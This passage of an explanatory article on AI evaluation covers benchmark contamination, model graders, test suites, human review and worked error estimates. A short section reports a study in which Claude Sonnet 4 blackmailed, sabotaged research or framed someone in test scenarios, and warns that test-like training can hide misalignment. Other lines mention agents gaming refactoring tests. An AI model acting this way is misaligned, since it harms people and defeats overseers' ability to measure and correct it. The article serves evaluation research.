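When the tool flags an item as contaminated, it is usually right, but it misses nearly half of the contaminated items. The labelled sample deliberately included many flagged items, so the tool could miss a larger share on an ordinary benchmark. It missed items mainly because the search service did not return some pages that people found. Flagging an item whenever the search returned anything was slightly more accurate (73%) than having GPT-5 read the results. Balepur and colleagues kept GPT-5 because its explanations helped them find mistakes.

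An item can be online without a model having memorised it. On MMLU, ten models averaged 85% on the items flagged as contaminated and 75% on the rest, but on eight of the twelve benchmarks they did slightly worse on the flagged items. Removing the flagged items also left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. The contamination check can therefore find items worth investigating, but it can't replace a comparison with performance on new items.

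The shortcut check tries to determine whether models that answer correctly without seeing the question have inferred it from the options. Models see only the options, choose one, and guess what the question was. If the choice is right but the guessed question is wrong, the item has a shortcut. Models could answer 83% of TruthfulQA without the questions, but only 6% of its items had shortcuts, because the models usually guessed the question too. Balepur and colleagues consider inferring the question less worrying than using a shortcut. However, they also found 47% of TruthfulQA online, and a model that had memorised an item could reconstruct its question from the options.

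The check for writing errors matters most to anyone who makes altered items. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by a language model. The ten models' average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, but the share of items flagged for having more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about a change in atomic number, the option marked correct is "zero" and an option marked wrong is "does not change". An evaluator could mistake the lower score on such items for overfitting. Models don't reliably repair faulty items either. When three models rewrote faulty TruthfulQA items, they introduced a new error in 56–68% of them.

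### Training on cases like the test

A model can also overfit to a safety test without seeing its exact items. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that give Claude an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test and trained the model on responses in which it did not misbehave. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation lowered it to 3%, and a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated assessment covering a wider range of situations. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to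 detect without doing much to reduce it.

A different kind of training did carry over. The model learned to advise users facing their own ethical dilemmas, a task that looks quite unlike the test. It improved as much on the test with about 1/28 of the data, and also did better on an older version of the separate assessment.

Because that assessment is broader than the original test, it can show that an improvement failed to generalize, but not how much of the improvement would remain on new blackmail scenarios of the same kind and difficulty. A biased grader could also hide a real improvement or make one appear where there was none. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, describes the assessment as automated but does not explain how it was graded.

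### Graders that know the public solutions

A grader may have learned the same public solutions as the model it is grading, and so might readily accept a patch that resembles the reference solution and look harder for faults in an unfamiliar one. Gerek and colleagues' rubrics favoured patches that resembled the reference, although memory was only one possible cause. OpenAI's experiment makes memory a more plausible cause, because the models that remembered solutions are the kind people use as graders. However, OpenAI did not test how those models grade.

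An evaluator can test whether a grader has memorized the reference solutions by giving it correct solutions to old public tasks and new private ones. Each group should include some solutions that resemble the reference and some that take a different approach. If the grader rejects the unusual solutions more often only on the public tasks, memorization is the likely cause. If it does so on both, it is probably biased toward the more obvious fix, and switching to private tasks won't solve the problem.

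## Combining tests, graders and human review

A test suite and a grader that make different mistakes can be used to check each other. When they disagree about an output, one of them is wrong, so a person should read that output. Mistakes are still possible when they agree, but usually less common, so people can review just a sample of those outputs.

### A working order

The exact checks come first, using programs to test whether the code parses and imports, the output has the required format, the model changed the test files, and the tests pass. Once written, these checks cost very little per output, and they catch faults that graders overlook. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of security repairs, compared two graders' verdicts with the results of running real attacks and unit tests on the patched code. The verdicts matched the results on only 76–81% of patches, partly because a grader that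 doesn't run the code can miss a syntax error.

A grader that only reads the tests can wrongly predict whether the code passes them, so reading the tests doesn't replace running them. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had to predict whether tests would pass from the patch, the reference solution, the test code and the whole project. It still made some errors, and one of the main causes was that it assumed what a function did without tracing the execution to the end.

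An evaluator can reject an output outright only for a failure no good output could have, such as code that doesn't import. A failed unit test is weaker evidence because the test may check for something that wasn't in the task.

Next, a grader reads the remaining outputs, including the ones that failed the tests. If it read only those that passed, it could find bad outputs that the tests had accepted but not good ones that they had rejected, so corrections could only lower the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, recommends letting a grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Outputs marked "Unknown" can go to people along with the disagreements.

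The grader should not see the test results at this stage, because it might copy them. Farrag cites two studies of graders that were given test results. In one, five of six graders rejected fewer acceptable patches when they had the official test results, and two of them then judged every patch correctly. In the other, telling two graders that all the tests had passed made no significant difference. Test results may well improve a grader's verdicts, but once the grader has seen them, its agreement with the tests is no longer independent evidence.

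Running code can settle some of the grader's objections before anyone has to read the output. If the objection is that a function fails on an empty list, the evaluator can run it on one. Jin and Chen's study of code review included a filter that similarly runs the fixes graders propose. It can reverse a rejection if, for example, the fix fails the tests or behaves no differently from the original program. In one of Farrag's comparisons, the filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections. Anyone who uses such a filter also needs to count the correct rejections it reverses.

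People then review every output on which the tests and the grader disagree, plus a random sample of those that both accepted and another of those that both rejected. The outputs should be shuffled together and shown without the verdicts, since a reviewer who knows that an output is in dispute will probably look harder for faults. The samples matter because the tests and the grader can both be wrong about the same output, as the two graders in *BAITBENCH* were.

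The final step is to report the test pass rate, the grader's acceptance rate and the human estimate side by side, with the counts behind them. Averaging the pass rate and the acceptance rate would only mix their errors. If nobody has checked the outputs, the evaluator can report how often the tests and the grader agree, but not how accurate either is. Similarly, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, an article on laboratory medicine, recommends the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" over sensitivity and specificity when a test can only be compared with an imperfect one.

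### Two hundred outputs

Suppose a model produces 200 outputs. The tests accept 120 and the grader accepts 106. People read all 46 disagreements and 20 outputs from each of the two groups on which the tests and the grader agree:

| | Outputs | Read by people | Found good | Estimated good in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 90 | 20 | 19 | 85.5 |
| Tests accept, grader rejects | 30 | 30 | 14 | 14 |
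| Tests reject, grader accepts | 16 | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 64 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 200 | 86 | | 104.5 |

One of the 20 sampled outputs that both the tests and the grader accepted was bad, so an estimated 95% of the 90 in that group, or 85.5, are good. This brings the model's estimated score to 104.5 out of 200, or about 52%, compared with 60% from the tests alone and 53% from the grader alone.

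The grader seems to have done almost perfectly, but the same figures show how many mistakes it made:

| | Tests | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs accepted | 4.5 + 16 = 20.5 | 4.5 + 11 = 15.5 |
| Good outputs rejected | 5 | 14 |
| Total errors | 25.5 | 29.5 |
| Error in the score | 15.5 outputs too many | 1.5 outputs too many |

The grader was wrong about roughly 30 of the 200 outputs, and its score is close to the true score only because its false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancel. The tests made fewer mistakes, but most were false acceptances, so their score is about 8 points too high. Someone choosing which individual outputs to use would do slightly better with the tests.

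The grader's lucky result would not carry over to a stronger model. At the same error rates, a model with a true score of 80% would get a measured score of only about 72.5%.

The 52% is uncertain. One bad output in a sample of 20 is compatible with 1 to 20 bad outputs among the 90 joint acceptances, and finding no good outputs in a sample of 20 is compatible with up to 9 among the 64 joint rejections. If both groups are at their extremes, the true share of good outputs could be as low as 44% or as high as 59%. Even this cautious range excludes the tests' figure of 60%. If there is time to label more outputs, most should be joint acceptances, where the uncertainty is largest.

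If people skipped the samples and read only the 46 disagreements, the evaluator would have to assume that the tests and the grader were right whenever they agreed. The estimate would rise to 109 good outputs, or 54.5%, and both the tests and the grader would look more accurate than they are.

Medical researchers call this shortcut discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and use a third test to settle only the disagreements. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) report that researchers generally advise against it because it gives biased estimates. Some modified versions also run the third test on a sample of the agreements, though the review calls for more research on whether this removes enough of the bias. The third test can also be wrong. So can human reviewers, and a larger sample won't correct their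 mistakes.

### SWE Atlas: several checks at once

Some benchmarks combine grading methods in their scoring rule. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) presents 284 tasks of three kinds: answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

In the 90 test-writing tasks, the agent gets a description of some behaviour that needs testing. It submits its new tests along with a manifest, a list of every test it added. The submission must pass three checks:

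1. A grader confirms that the manifest describes the tests accurately.
2. A program runs the tests on the working code, where they must pass. It then runs them on a copy in which the function under test does nothing useful, and there they must fail.
3. A grader marks a rubric. The criteria for what the tests must cover are mandatory. Others, such as whether the tests follow the project's conventions, don't affect the score.

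The second check is a simple form of mutation testing, which means breaking the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail. It caught a flawed test that GPT-5.4 wrote for paperless-ngx, a document manager. The function under test applies rules to incoming mail, and the broken copy only returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested messages that the program had already handled, for which the correct behaviour is to change nothing and return 0, so its test passed on the broken copy too. The reference solution tested cases with a visible effect, such as marking unread messages as read.

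This kind of mutation test is easy to pass because even one ordinary test will usually fail when the whole function is removed. The rubric is needed to check whether the tests cover edge cases and things that should stay unchanged. Eight models run in the same setup all passed the mutation check more often than the mandatory rubric, typically by 10 to 15 points.

The gap was wider for refactoring, at about 15 to 40 points. Graded on tests alone, every model would have scored between 60% and 80%. But an agent can pass those tests by adding the new code and leaving the old duplicates in place, which defeats the purpose of the task.

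Requiring an output to pass every check reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. In the invented example, requiring outputs to pass both the tests and the grader would leave 90, only 4 or 5 of them bad, but would also reject 19 good ones. The model would score 45% instead of 52%.

The more mandatory criteria a rubric has, the more likely a grader is to reject a perfect answer by mistake. The codebase questions in SWE Atlas average 10.5 criteria each, all mandatory. If a grader wrongly failed each criterion 1% of the time, independently, it would reject about 10% of perfect answers.

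Raghavendra and colleagues took some precautions against this. Three experts reviewed each task, and a criterion was dropped if at least two of them found it invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Their chosen grader, Claude Opus 4.5, had a kappa of 0.88 with people on 200 verdicts. That is high, but it measures agreement on individual criteria, and the score depends on getting all of them right.

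### Should a model judge outputs or write tests for them?

A language model can also write tests for an evaluation. People can inspect a test, it applies the same checks to every output, and running it on another thousand outputs takes very little compute. However, models write unreliable tests, even for problems where they judge outputs well.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models judge code and how well they write tests for it, using the same 2,464 solutions to the 164 HumanEval problems. Of these solutions, 1,560 passed a much stronger version of the benchmark's tests and 904 failed. Each model judged the solutions one at a time. It also wrote a test suite for each problem from the description alone, and the researchers ran the solutions against those tests.

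Four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged the solutions with an F1 between 0.74 and 0.90. Their test suites rejected 94–98% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19–42% of the correct ones. The largest model's test suites had an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.90 for its judgments.

The usual fault was a wrong expected value. In a separate check of 164 test suites written by the 14-billion-parameter model, 70% ran properly but rejected the reference solution because an assertion failed. For the function that returns the sorted common elements of two lists, such a suite might reasonably use [6, 8, 1] as both lists but expect [1, 8, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8], so every correct program would fail.

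A test suite is also fragile because a solution must pass every test, so one mistaken test can cause the suite to reject every correct solution. A mistaken judgment by a grader affects only the solution being graded. If a model writes ten independent tests and gets each expected value right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time.

The models wrote these suites in one go, without reasoning first or running any code. On 80 of the problems, the researchers let two stronger models reason briefly before writing the tests. The share of correct solutions accepted by Claude Opus 4.8's suites rose from 49% to 79%. For GPT-5.1, the share fell from 39% to 32%, which could be due to chance. Both models were still better at judging solutions than at writing tests.

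Chen and colleagues found two remedies that both need a correct solution to the problem. One is to discard any test suite that rejects that solution. For most of the models, the remaining suites wrongly rejected no more than about 5% of other correct solutions, but only 5–39% of the suites were kept. The other remedy is to run the correct solution and replace each wrong expected value with its output. One model had chosen useful test inputs but miscalculated the expected values, so this correction raised the usable share of its suites from 21% to 69%, and they still caught about 95% of wrong solutions.

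The repaired suites were less accurate on solutions written by other families of models, wrongly rejecting 8% to 16% of the correct ones, depending on which model had written the suite. Some tests evidently relied on details that a correct program doesn't need.

Full coding agents, which can explore a project and run code, have the same trouble on larger tasks. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had twelve of them write tests for 619 reported issues. The researchers then ran the tests on 82,579 patches that other agents had written, about a third of them correct. The table shows three of the agents:

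| Test writer | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

The last column is the benchmark's main score. A suite counts only if it fails on the original code, passes on the reference solution, accepts every correct patch and rejects every wrong one. Tasks average 133 patches and a single mistake loses credit, so 9.2% makes the tests seem worse than they usually are. The differences in that column could also be due to chance. The middle columns are more useful for most purposes, and Claude Opus 5 comes out ahead there because its tests rejected nearly as many wrong patches as GPT-5.6 Sol's and accepted many more correct ones.

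These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary work, because Lu and colleagues removed issues that test-writing agents handled consistently. The labels also come from the benchmarks' official tests, which can be wrong, though the researchers screened out weak ones.

In one case, the web server Caddy failed to start when given several default addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test didn't, so it accepted a patch labelled wrong. It also required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. The issue mentions neither requirement, so it isn't clear that the test was wrong either time.

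When Raghavendra and colleagues compared ways of choosing among patches in *Agentic Rubrics*, a plain grader did slightly better than tests written by an agent, and a grader with a rubric did better still. They gave a score of zero whenever the agent failed to produce a usable test file, so part of the tests' lower score may come from tests that never ran. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports weaknesses in both approaches. For a small share of problems, up to 10% of an agent's tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. Graders that didn't run code could rely on superficial cues.

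Whether to rely on a model's tests or its judgment therefore depends mostly on whether a correct solution is available. If there is one, the model can propose test inputs and the solution can supply the expected values. The suite can then grade any number of outputs with little extra work. If there is no correct solution, the model's judgment is usually a better guide than its tests. A failure on an unvalidated test should count as a reason to look at the output, not as proof that the output is wrong.

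### Who has the last word?

People who build evaluations disagree about what to do when checks conflict, and there are good reasons for each position.

The argument for exact checks is that a confident explanation can sway a grader but has no effect on the value a program returns. *PATCHEVAL* therefore treats running the code as the standard and a grader as an approximation that takes fewer resources. The argument is strongest when a system is being optimised against the score, which is why Wahi let simple programs overrule the grader.

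But an exact check can reject a correct answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the scoring program rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…", among other faults. The model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and the agent setup was made less restrictive.

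Graders are more useful than tests where tests are missing or too narrow. Ordinary tests can't establish whether a refactoring has removed duplicated code, and in *EvilGenie* graders caught shortcuts that the held-out tests had accepted. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), researchers trained a model on solutions that either graders or tests had approved. The graders' selections worked about as well as those of well-structured test suites and better than those of minimal ones. This result concerns average usefulness for training, and a grader can still be badly wrong about an individual solution.

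People should judge whether an output is useful. The maintainers in METR's study would have refused about half of the patches that passed the tests. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. The benchmark marked this as a failure. Only the people who set the task can say whether the agent was supposed to serve the customer or enforce the policy, and therefore whether it failed. However, human review is slow, and METR also found it inconsistent.

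These positions conflict mainly when a single authority has to rule on the whole output. Usually an evaluator can give each requirement to whatever settles it best:

| Task | Who or what decides | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Function with a precise specification, or a formal proof | Exact checks | People approve the specification or the formal statement |
| Security repair | Exact checks that run the attack and the ordinary tests | A grader looks for other ways in |
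| Refactoring | Tests for unchanged behaviour, a grader for whether the reorganisation is complete | Experts write the rubric and remove bad criteria |
| Short answer in free wording | A grader with a stored answer | People check the stored answers |
| Customer-support conversation | A database query for whether the refund went through, a grader for the tone | People mark a sample to check the grader |
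| Research report | Experts in the subject | A grader checks whether the sources support the claims |
| Patch that a project may merge | The maintainers | Tests and a grader find the obvious failures first |

When people conclude that a test or criterion is wrong, they should correct it and rescore every output. Changing only the verdict that drew their attention would favour whichever model's outputs were read more closely.
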